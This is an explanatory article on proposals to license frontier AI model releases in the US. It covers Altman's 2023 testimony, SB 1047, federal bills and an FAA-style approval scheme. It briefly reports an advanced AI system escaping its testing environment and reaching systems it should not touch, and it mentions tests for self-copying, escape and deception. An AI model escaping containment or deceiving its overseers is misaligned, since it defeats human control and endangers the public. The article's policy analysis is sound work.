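# Mandatory licensing of frontier AI model releases: the proposals and the debate over their scope

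## What is a licence to release an AI model?

A licence to release an AI model is official permission that a developer needs before it may lawfully offer the model to anyone outside the company. Governments already license medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors in a similar way. No US statute requires such a licence for AI models. The MONITOR Act, a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in early December 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

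### What a licence would cover

Licensing proposals concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was one when it launched in the summer of 2026. Writers disagree about whether the definition should include danger. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by two dozen researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by letting a non-expert make a biological weapon. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they wanted come before anyone knows what a model can do. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) defined frontier models only by comparison with the most advanced systems.

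Neither version gives a court much guidance, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge this about their own. Legislators have turned to measurable quantities. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill that Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, the arithmetic used to train a model. A data centre with 25,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would need about 46 days to reach that threshold. The bill also counts later rounds of training, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

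Training produces weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. They are stored in an ordinary computer file, and anyone who has it can run and alter the model. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. NVIDIA released the weights of StyleGAN, a generator of realistic human faces, in February 2019, and fake social media accounts with StyleGAN faces appeared later that year. StyleGAN was a narrow model, but developers also release the weights of general-purpose models, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

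Releasing a model means making it available outside the company, either as a service or by publishing the weights. A release can happen in stages. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration agreed, according to the Center for American Progress. The first stage would probably have counted as deployment under the FRONTIER Act, which covers any supply to a third party for use but exempts supply mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Internal deployment means that the developer uses its own model inside the company, for example when engineers let an unreleased model write and run code on company servers.

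### Silence is not permission

Under a licence, a developer may not release a model until the regulator approves it, however long that takes. This distinguishes a licence from a notification rule with a waiting period, under which a developer sends the regulator its test results and may release the model once the period ends, even if the regulator was too overworked or undecided to reply.

The default also determines who bears the burden of proof. Anderljung and colleagues describe a deployment licence that the authority would grant and keep in force only if the developer showed that it met a set of safety standards. Under most other rules, officials have to find any fault themselves in time to act on it.

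The word "licence" can mislead. The July FRONTIER Act licenses independent verification organisations, private auditors that check developers' safety practices, but does not require a licence for any model.

### The ladder of instruments

Governments also have weaker tools than a licence, and most proposals combine several. The table ranks them roughly by how much power each gives the state to hold back a release.

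| Instrument | What the state learns | What it can stop | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | What comes out in court | Nothing directly; the fear of damages may deter | After the harm |
| Registration | Who builds frontier models | Unregistered activity | Usually before release |
| Disclosure | What developers report about their models and safeguards | False or missing reports | At or before release |
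| Compulsory testing without a veto | What the testers find | Release before the tests end | Before release |
| Emergency order | Whatever tests, reports or incidents bring to light | A model that officials judge gravely dangerous | Once they know of the danger |
| Licence | Whatever evidence the agency demands | Any release it has not approved | Before release, and later by withdrawal |

Heron is an imaginary AI model. Its developer finishes training it on 1 March and wants to launch it on 1 June. Nobody at the company has noticed that Heron, given a few common software tools, can break into hospital computer systems.

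Under liability alone, the developer releases Heron on 1 June without filing anything, though a prudent developer keeps its test records and buys insurance. In August criminals use Heron to attack a chain of hospitals. The victims sue, and perhaps two years later a court awards damages. The prospect of that judgment might have made the company test more thoroughly in April. When liability prevents harm, it does so through this incentive, which weakens once the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns.

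Registration doesn't change the launch date, but it gives officials the developer's name, so they know whom to call in August. Disclosure requires the developer to publish information as well. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes both duties. Large developers would register and publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, and every frontier developer would publish information on a new model before or when deploying it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, on a related bill, lists what such a report contains, including intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Heron's report doesn't mention hospitals because the company never looked into that danger. Even if it had looked and reported the danger truthfully, a pure disclosure law would have let it launch. State legislators have favoured disclosure since the fight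 over SB 1047, an earlier California bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several later state bills emphasised transparency more and liability less.

Compulsory testing does delay the launch. Outside testers start on 1 May and need six weeks to give Heron the tools and find out what it can do to a hospital, so it cannot launch before 12 June. The company is then free to launch the next day despite their findings. It probably won't, because the testers' report would be key evidence against it in any later lawsuit. Testing without a veto therefore has more force where the company can be held liable. A coalition letter to the Senate, published in September by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), belongs near this rung. The signatories wanted mandatory independent evaluations and binding government standards, but did not ask that each release wait for a permit.

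An emergency order lets officials act on what the testers found if the danger is grave enough. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill limits "catastrophic" to risks on the scale of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Officials would have to decide quickly whether Heron qualifies. If the testers had missed the problem, the order would come in August, after the first attack.

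It would also require the developer to still control the model. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could then order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That works for a service that runs on the company's own computers. But if the company had published Heron's weights in June, an order to the company could not stop the copies other people had downloaded.

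Under a licence, the company applies on 1 May and does not launch on 1 June. The agency asks for tests against hospital software, the company runs them in July, and on 20 August the agency approves Heron as a monitored service, with its weights kept private. The agency could also have refused. The developer still has duties after approval, because a model can become more capable after release. Anderljung and colleagues point to further training, new tools, and users' discovery that asking a model to reason step by step improves its answers. A licence would therefore need a rule for when a changed model counts as a new one. The FRONTIER Act has a list, written for its own purposes, that a licence could use. It includes publishing the weights and letting customers train the model further.

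If Heron had been harmless, the same eleven weeks would have gone by.

### Licensing the developer or the model

Anderljung and colleagues write that a government could license "either the activity or the entity". A licence for the entity works like a bank's. The company shows once that it has competent staff, good security and sound testing procedures, and can then release models until the licence expires or the regulator withdraws it. This is quick, and the regulator does not have to approve each model separately. But a careful company can still build a model that surprises it, and a review of the company's procedures might not catch that model. Particular abilities have sometimes appeared quite suddenly as models grew, though researchers dispute how to interpret that evidence.

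A licence for each model deals with that problem directly, but every release then has to wait for approval. A regulator can combine the two approaches by licensing companies for routine releases and requiring separate approval for models that go well beyond their predecessors.

### Licensing release or training

A developer could also need a licence before it starts training a model. At that point there is no model to test, so the conditions have to concern the developer's conduct. Anderljung and colleagues suggest security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. They treat this licence as a possible complement to a release licence, and give several reasons why a release licence might come too late.

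One reason is theft. Training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars when they wrote, but running one costs far less, so a thief gets the benefit without the training expense, and can take the weights before any regulator has seen an application. Weights can also leak, as happened after Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023. Meta gave the language model's weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week people had posted the file on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. This reason seems to support strict security rules more than licensing, since a legislature could require developers to secure their weights without requiring permission to train.

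Their other main reason was that models are used before release. Developers test models with paid testers and use them internally, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may never be sold, because the company earns more by using them to develop products or inventions to sell. A release licence would not cover these models.

In 2023 the danger from unreleased models was mostly a forecast. In July 2026 Representative Houchin said in a statement on Rep. Trahan's website that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, "reaching systems it was never supposed to touch". A rule that applies only from launch day would not cover an incident like that. The coalition behind the September letter reached the same conclusion and called for more examination of models before internal as well as external deployment.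 Hashim and colleagues write that the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft from December, would have government evaluators test models before both kinds of deployment.

Requiring a licence before training, rather than before release, involves officials in research that may come to nothing. It also burdens newcomers most, and Anderljung and colleagues proposed subsidies to help them. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and warned that requiring it for the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

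### Why act before release at all?

The basic reason for requiring a licence before release is that some harms cannot be undone or adequately compensated. No court can adequately compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic, and nobody can recall model weights that strangers have already copied. A rule that takes effect only after such harm comes too late. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argued for mandatory vetting on this ground, citing bioweapons and sophisticated cyberattacks. He conceded that the catastrophes were "still theoretical" but wrote that the capabilities were not, especially in cyber.

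The basic objection to requiring a licence is that it holds back useful models whose harms are uncertain. Every model has to wait for approval, including the many that would have hurt no one. The loss is hard to see because it consists of research that starts later and software flaws that go unfixed for longer. Some of it is irreversible, as when a treatment arrives too late for a patient.

The regulator may also learn less from waiting than it hopes. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything it might do, and Anderljung and colleagues themselves describe gradual release to groups of users as a key way developers have learned what their models can do and where they fail. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of its abilities. Supporters of licensing can reply that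 this is a reason to approve releases in stages, while opponents can reply that a regulator who cannot know in advance what a model will do will be tempted to keep refusing approval.

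## Who first proposed licensing, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that a federal agency should keep some algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe. Licensing came under serious discussion in Congress on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for it before a Senate subcommittee.

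### Altman's request

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. According to the official record in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman began by proposing a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted to require models to pass tests before deployment, such as one for whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results.

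Altman's written statement asked for less than his spoken testimony. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. Congress could have followed this suggestion by requiring only registration.

Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on which models he meant. Altman said that a threshold based on training compute would be the easiest to set, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred one based on what a model could do, and offered two examples off the cuff: helping to create novel biological agents, and influencing a person's behaviour or beliefs. The second is so broad that it might have covered models already on sale, since Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, had just told the senators about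 research in which language models changed their users' views. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for AI that approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, and not for what the models of 2023 could do.

He was consistent all morning about small firms and open source. He said the regulatory pressure "should be on us" and on Google and the few others in the lead. He wanted to leave room for startups, independent researchers and open-source projects, but did not exempt them from every rule, because a smaller model could still do great harm. Critics later said his real aim was protection from rivals.

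Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed this approach. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and to rely on existing agencies. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether developers should need a licence for these tools, she conceded only "some of them, potentially, yes". Her position attracted less attention than Altman's that week, but a version of it helped defeat California's bill the following year.

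### Microsoft adds the data centre

Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, endorsed Altman's call nine days later in a white paper, *Governing AI*, that gave much more detail. Microsoft proposed a new regulator and a licence to develop or deploy a "highly capable" model. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, have staff and outsiders test the model before release, and monitor it afterwards. The company proposed starting with a compute threshold, which it called imperfect and unlikely to last, and soon replacing it with one based on capabilities.

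Microsoft also wanted to license the data centres. A regulator that licenses only developers needs a way to find them, and the people who run the machines would notice anyone training a frontier model. The supercomputer that Microsoft had built for OpenAI in Iowa, for example, contained more than 10,000 advanced chips. Under the proposal, data-centre operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity and physical security, and might have to report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. The regulator could then check whether the customer had a licence. Microsoft sold data-centre capacity, so it could have benefited from this arrangement, though its plan let developers build their own facilities if they met the same standards.

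One line of the plan would have developers deploy a powerful model only for permitted uses and inside a licensed data centre. Taken literally, that rules out publishing the model's weights. Altman had told the senators that he did not want to slow down open-source efforts.

### Matheny and the security case

Jason Matheny approached the subject as a national security issue. He had led White House policy on technology and national security before becoming head of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. In March 2023, two months before Altman's appearance, he told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that AI could help people design cyber weapons and biological weapons. He suggested that the government consider a regulatory framework and track where the most powerful computing hardware went.

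Matheny's written testimony in spring and summer 2023 asked for reporting, risk assessment and testing, not a licence to release models. In April, Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told a Senate defence subcommittee that the government should make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. It could use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over private industry. The only licences he mentioned were for harmless uses of advanced chips, and officials could throttle those chips remotely if necessary. In June, Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations to the House science committee. He also wanted developers to assess risks before training and test models before deployment.

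Matheny was also worried about theft, which a release licence does little to prevent. In a *Washington Post* article that August, which GlobeSt (2023) summarised, he pointed to the LLaMA leak and warned that a single theft or leak might be impossible to reverse. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, but did not require them to get approval for a release.

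### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had chaired the May hearing, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a one-page framework for legislation. Its first item was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. Developers would need a licence if they built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. This was broader than Altman's request because it included GPT-4, which was already on the market, and facial recognition, which has little to do with frontier models.

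To get a licence, a developer would register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would apply to its staff. Most of these conditions concern how a company runs itself, so the framework reads more like a licence for the developer than for each model. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, seems to have understood it more strictly. He compared it to a driving licence and said you could not offer a model or an application "until you pass through that gate" (Quartz, 2023). The framework was only a page long and could be read either way. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), Microsoft said the plan struck a sensible balance.

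Blumenthal hoped to pass legislation by the end of 2023, according to Quartz. Congress did not.

### What the licence was for

The senators who liked the idea of a licence wanted it to solve different problems, which would call for different kinds of licence. Blumenthal, who had been attorney general of Connecticut for twenty years, began with consumer protection. He opened the May hearing by playing a fake recording of his own voice, then asked about chatbots that gave wrong answers on drug interactions and about labels like those on food. Marcus made the proposal that best fit this concern, a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before a product reached 100 million people. Because the review would depend on the number of users, a dangerous model with few customers might never need one.

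Graham used the consumer argument too, but he is better remembered for comparing AI to nuclear power. Nobody can simply decide to build a reactor, he said, because a commission licenses reactors and governs how companies build them. If AI is hazardous in the way reactors are, even a model with ten users could need a licence, and the licence should probably come before training, just as a reactor's comes before construction. One weakness of the comparison is that a reactor does one thing, whereas the same AI model can write a joke or help with election fraud. Hirono came close to making this point, as she could not picture a licensing scheme that would cope with such a range of uses.

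Senator Peter Welch wanted a check on powerful companies. He cited as precedents the commission that Congress created when railroads were "running rampant over the interest of farmers", and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices Wall Street. He also thought that AI systems should need a licence and independent tests. But licensing is poorly suited to restraining big companies, which can usually afford the paperwork better than small ones. Hawley raised a related objection in May, saying that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate. He preferred to let injured people sue. By September he had accepted licensing as part of a framework that also let people sue and tried to keep industry from controlling the regulator.

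The national security argument led to the narrowest licensing proposal. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed requiring developers to obtain a licence before releasing a frontier model. The decision to grant one would depend only on safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, not on concerns such as wrong medical advice or market power. The type of licence would determine how widely a developer could share the model.

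Blumenthal's emphasis moved in the same direction. In July 2023 he still listed limits on AI in elections alongside licensing and outside audits, according to a Tech Policy Press transcript. By September 2024 he still listed licensing, but he was now warning of AI as smart as people that could deceive them and have "a mind of its own" in warfare, according to another transcript from the site.

### SB 1047

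With Congress stalled, the debate moved to California, where State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, plus some expensive modified versions. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and make sure it could be shut down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

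That prohibition resembles a licence, but the developer made the judgment itself and didn't need an official's prior approval. The company in the Heron example, which never thought of hospitals, could have launched on 1 June. California's attorney general could have sued later. Under the final version of the bill, a first violation could bring a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, but only if it caused actual harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener's original draft was somewhat closer to a licence because it would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to which developers would certify their compliance. Wiener removed the division in August 2024 after the industry objected.

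OpenAI opposed the bill even so, arguing that the federal government should set rules for frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he said that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Montgomery had made a similar point to the Senate.

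The point about small models has some merit, but it supports covering more models, or choosing them by capability, rather than exempting the largest. Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also has a threshold of 10^26 operations. It mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and doesn't forbid them from releasing an unreasonably risky model. He evidently accepted size as a way of choosing models when the duties were lighter.

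### The federal turn of 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, ending its 10^26 reporting rule. Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, his first appearance before Congress in two years, for a hearing about beating China in AI. According to Fortune (2025), he stressed that ill-considered rules should not slow American companies down. When Senator Ted Cruz asked about a heavy-handed system of prior approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

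This was a large change, though he had raised the same concern before. When asked in 2023 about the dangers of an agency, he first named the risk of slowing American industry until China or another country moved ahead. He now gave that risk more weight. Competition with China had also once been an argument for safety rules. Matheny told the House in 2023 that the United States could lose its lead after one major accident, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power, and that government safety standards had helped American aircraft and medicines win customers' trust. By 2025 the administration and the leading companies mostly treated regulation as a competitive disadvantage. No AI accident on that scale had occurred to support Matheny's argument, while the harm from delay was easy to describe.

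In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The Senate did not pass a federal licensing requirement either. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would have set up a testing programme, including classified testing, for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, would have housed the programme. Officials would have looked for signs that a system might escape human control or help a foreign adversary. Older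 concerns, including damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market, came further down the bill's list of risks.

Developers would have had to take part and hand over what the department requested, including code, training data and weights. Nobody could have deployed a covered system without complying, and violators would have faced a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have sent Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days.

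The bill required developers to take part in testing, but it did not require their systems to pass, and it gave the department no power to refuse a release because of the results. It therefore belongs with compulsory testing without a veto, although its bar on deployment resembled a licence and was stronger than anything in SB 1047. The difference from licensing might have been smaller in practice, because a developer was not in compliance until it had answered the department's requests, and officials who disliked a model could have kept making them. That developer could at least have argued in court that it had done everything the law required, which an applicant still waiting for a licence cannot do.

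## How would an application for a licence be judged?

Neither Altman nor the senators who took up his idea in 2023 explained how officials would decide whether to grant a licence. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) gives the most detailed answer. It proposes a scheme of approval regulation, in which a company may not sell a product until a regulator has judged the evidence on it. Most of the scheme follows the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) process for certifying new types of aircraft. A new agency in the Department of Energy, the Federal AI Administration, would run it, though Salvador thought another department would do equally well.

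The process begins before the model exists. A developer goes through four stages before release and needs the agency's approval to complete each one.

### Permission to train

In the first stage, the developer and the agency informally discuss which features the developer could hope to prove safe and when it wants to launch. The developer also reports how much compute it plans to use. A project that plans to use more than 10^26 operations must go through the full process. A smaller project can normally go ahead without it, though the agency could require it for one with an unusual design. When Salvador was writing, in August 2024, no existing model had exceeded the compute threshold.

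The developer then applies for permission to train. It describes the model's design and training data, the schedule, the safety measures, and the security of every data centre where it will train or store the model. It must also forecast, with a margin of error, how well each checkpoint (a copy of the model routinely saved partway through training) will do on standard tests. The forecasts determine how heavily the developer must guard the model. The developer has a reason to be accurate, because forecasting too high means paying for security it doesn't need and forecasting too low risks a halt later. A board of agency officials and independent experts checks the forecasts and the security arrangements, and the developer may not start training unless the board can verify them.

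Training takes several months. The developer tests each checkpoint, and inspectors check that the developer is following the plan. If a result falls outside the forecast range, the developer has to revise its forecasts, and the agency can demand tighter security. In an extreme case, the board can stop the training. Salvador's example is a model that already matches the best existing systems a third of the way through training and looks likely to improve a lot more.

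During the same months, the agency and the developer also settle the requirements the finished model must meet. The agency takes the lead in writing the list of requirements, called the certification basis, and the developer takes the lead in planning experiments to show that the model meets each one. The FAA's lists are very exact. For example, a twin-engine airliner that has reached 400 feet after take-off must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32. Salvador did not write such a list for AI, but he gave a few examples of what it might contain, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers on a test for social bias.

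### Tests, arguments and the decision

Once training is over, the developer carries out the planned experiments. Some measure what the model can do, and others try to provoke it into misbehaving or to get round its safeguards. Testers are supposed to draw out the worst the model is capable of, using whatever its future users will have. If customers will be able to train the model further, the testers should do so too. Agency staff check the developer's results by watching some of the experiments, repeating others without revealing in advance which ones, and building up private tests of their own over time. The FAA similarly sends up its own pilots to check flight-test data. The licensing agency needs full access to the model, including the weights, to do this work.

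A single test result can rarely show that a model meets a broad requirement, so the developer has to combine results in a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Salvador suggests a notation that engineers already use for submarines, railways and air traffic control. It breaks a large claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence.

Suppose Heron's developer had discovered the danger to hospitals and still wanted to sell Heron as a monitored service. Its main claim would be that criminals could not use the service to shut down a hospital. One branch of the argument might be that Heron refuses 99% of such requests, and another that staff cut off 95% of the remaining attackers in time. If the two safeguards fail independently, only one attempt in 2,000 succeeds. But a criminal who passes off an attack as a routine security check might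 fool both the model and the staff, in which case far more attempts would succeed, and a reviewer who checked each number separately would miss this.

The board goes through the requirements one by one and then judges the model as a whole. When it can't confirm that the model meets a requirement, it can ask for more experiments or a better argument. If it decides that the model cannot meet the requirement as it stands, the developer can either alter the model, which means repeating a large sample of the tests, or apply for a narrower release to which the requirement doesn't apply. For instance, Heron might go only to hospitals' own security teams. Salvador thinks developers may prefer the narrower release.

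A developer whose application succeeds receives two documents. The first sets the conditions of release, including who may have access and what monitoring, security and shutdown procedures the developer must maintain. Deploying the model in any other way is illegal. The second sets out the developer's continuing duties.

### After the licence

After release, the developer and the agency periodically retest the model with the newest tools and techniques. The developer reports incidents and near misses to a central database and tells the agency before retraining the model to fix a fault. The model normally stays in service while testers repeat some evaluations. Inspectors also visit to check whether the developer is meeting the licence conditions. If it isn't, the agency can fine it, or suspend or revoke the licence.

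Salvador saw no need for regular renewal, given how fast the frontier moves. Sexton, in his memo for Third Way, wanted every decision to block or release a model to have a time limit. A time limit seems safer for models that stay in use for years, because the developer has to make its case again when a licence expires, whereas an agency has to build the case itself to revoke a permanent licence. But renewals would take up staff who could be reviewing new models.

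### Medicines, aircraft and reactors

The history of medicines shows why a government might want this much control. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common drug for throat infections after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. The FDA had only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended this to 180 days and required clinical trials to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

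The design borrows close supervision of testing and wide powers of inspection from the FDA, and most of its structure from the FAA. The nearest American precedent for its two permissions, one to train and one to release, is nuclear power. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the builder of a reactor must meet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's requirements for both a construction permit and an operating licence. They also compare the accident-prevention features that the commission requires with measures an AI developer might have to take, such as cutting a model off from outside networks and preventing anyone from copying its weights out of the company.

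Unlike a drug, an airliner or a reactor, a frontier model has no single intended use. A drug company applies to treat a particular disease, so the FDA can weigh the harm against the benefit and accept side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a headache pill. A frontier model's harmful and beneficial uses often depend on the same skill. If Heron can find the flaws in a hospital's software, it can find them for criminals or for the hospital's engineers. The main technical difficulty with licensing, according to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), is that someone has to define standards that do not depend on the application. Salvador would vary the requirements with the way the developer will deploy the model, so that a model for trusted employees faces fewer of them than one for the public. This controls who gets the model,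 but the agency would still have to decide how to weigh a cure against a cyberattack.

Castro rejected the comparison with medicines in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (May 2026). He argued that a drug acts physically on the body, while a model is an information product, more like software or publishing, and that the United States punishes unlawful publications afterwards rather than approving them beforehand. His description fits a model that answers questions better than it fits one that can operate a computer by itself.

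Models also change after approval. An FDA-approved drug keeps the same active ingredient, and an aircraft maker has to build each new plane to the certified design, but an AI developer may retrain its model every few weeks. Salvador's plan to repeat only a sample of the tests after each change would spare the agency a constant stream of new applications, but would probably miss some harmful changes.

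The comparisons are weakest on how much risk is acceptable. The FAA's rules for commercial space launches cap expected casualties from debris, toxic release and blast at 0.0001 per launch, or one for every 10,000 launches. Engineers can estimate that number from physics and past failures. The FDA has more than a century of experience with harm from drugs and an office of statisticians to interpret the evidence. AI has no agreed limit on risk and no good way to calculate whether a model is under one. As Salvador reports, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, argued with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that AI is a poor match for "the world of large samples and well-defined risks" in which approval regulation works.

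Regulators can manage without an exact number. Salvador mentions the option of requiring developers to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, provided that it is already below a level that everyone would call unacceptable. People would then disagree about what counts as "reasonably" practicable and what counts as "unacceptable". Legislators would probably have to settle some of that in advance, since otherwise each board would apply its own view.

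Castro also warned about delay, writing that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while AI companies often develop a model in months. The aircraft figure is a poor guide to how long AI reviews would take, because a new airliner needs thousands of hours of flight tests. Clinical trials can take a decade, partly because researchers have to wait to see how a drug affects people. Once a drug company has its results, the FDA takes six to ten months to review them. Most tests of an AI model run on computers and could finish much sooner, and Salvador's proposal would save more time by having the two sides agree on the tests while the model is still in training. But even six months is a long time in frontier AI development. Mark and Scher, who consider approval regulation a sound policy, still worry that an agency may be unable to write rules fast enough to keep up with AI.

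### Who can write the list?

Salvador graded twelve difficulties with his own design. He called five of them "deep", meaning that approval regulation cannot succeed without much more work on them. Two of the five are central to judging an application: writing a list of requirements that is sufficient for safety, and showing that a model meets them.

The FAA's list is long because regulators have learned from decades of aviation accidents and near misses. It even requires a way for flight attendants to enter the cockpit if the pilots become incapacitated. AI has a much shorter record. Carpenter and Ezell warned of what they called the Lucretius problem, in which regulators assume that the worst harm they have seen is the worst that can happen. An agency whose worst case so far was an attack on banks might write ten requirements about banks and none about hospitals, and Heron would pass. Requirements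 can also miss dangers that arise only when the parts of a system interact badly, even though each part works.

Guha and colleagues, most of whom work in law or computer science at Stanford, add that experts disagree about what the standards should be. They also argue that regulators cannot pursue safety, accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias all at once, because progress on one can set back another. This is a bigger problem for Salvador, whose list would cover bias and misinformation as well as catastrophes, than for a licence limited to security threats, like the one Senator Romney and his colleagues proposed in 2024.

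Even with a narrow list, someone has to decide what counts as evidence of danger. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour and got the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on obtaining them. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia offered substantially similar pointers. They compared the alarm to that of 2010, when many people feared that synthetic biology would let amateurs make bioweapons, a danger that did not materialise. A good test therefore has to measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

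In cybersecurity, the answer to that question has changed since 2023. Castro opposes licensing, but he quotes Anthropic's statement that only the very best human experts may still outdo frontier models at finding and exploiting software flaws, and he calls the concern legitimate. An agency could at least begin with requirements on hacking ability, which testers can measure by having a model attack real software in a closed environment. These requirements would leave out dangers that nobody can safely test in full, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic.

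Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief on the work of Guha and colleagues, estimated that it would take "months, if not years" to set up an agency and agree on criteria and standards. This delay could be a reason to start early as much as a reason not to start. Schuett and colleagues propose starting without a finished list, by first holding developers to broad principles under close supervision and then replacing these with specific rules as regulators learn. They reason that developers know most about safety techniques but have the wrong incentives, and that officials are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed instructions. Salvador agrees that early lists may have to lean towards principles.

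Principles create more trouble under a licence than under other rules, however. If a law forbids unreasonable risks, a developer that is unsure what this means can take legal advice and launch. Under a licence, it has to wait for officials to approve the release, and a vague standard gives them more reasons to withhold approval. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty. The largest probably can, at least if the agency publishes its decisions and reasons so that later applicants can learn from them.

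### Can the agency trust the tests?

An applicant may cheat, as companies in other regulated industries have. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. It stalled regulators with technical-sounding explanations until August 2015, when an employee defied his supervisors and told the regulators the truth. In 2014 Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the 737 MAX from one requirement, and hid what it knew about unsafe systems on the aircraft. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people, and Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion.

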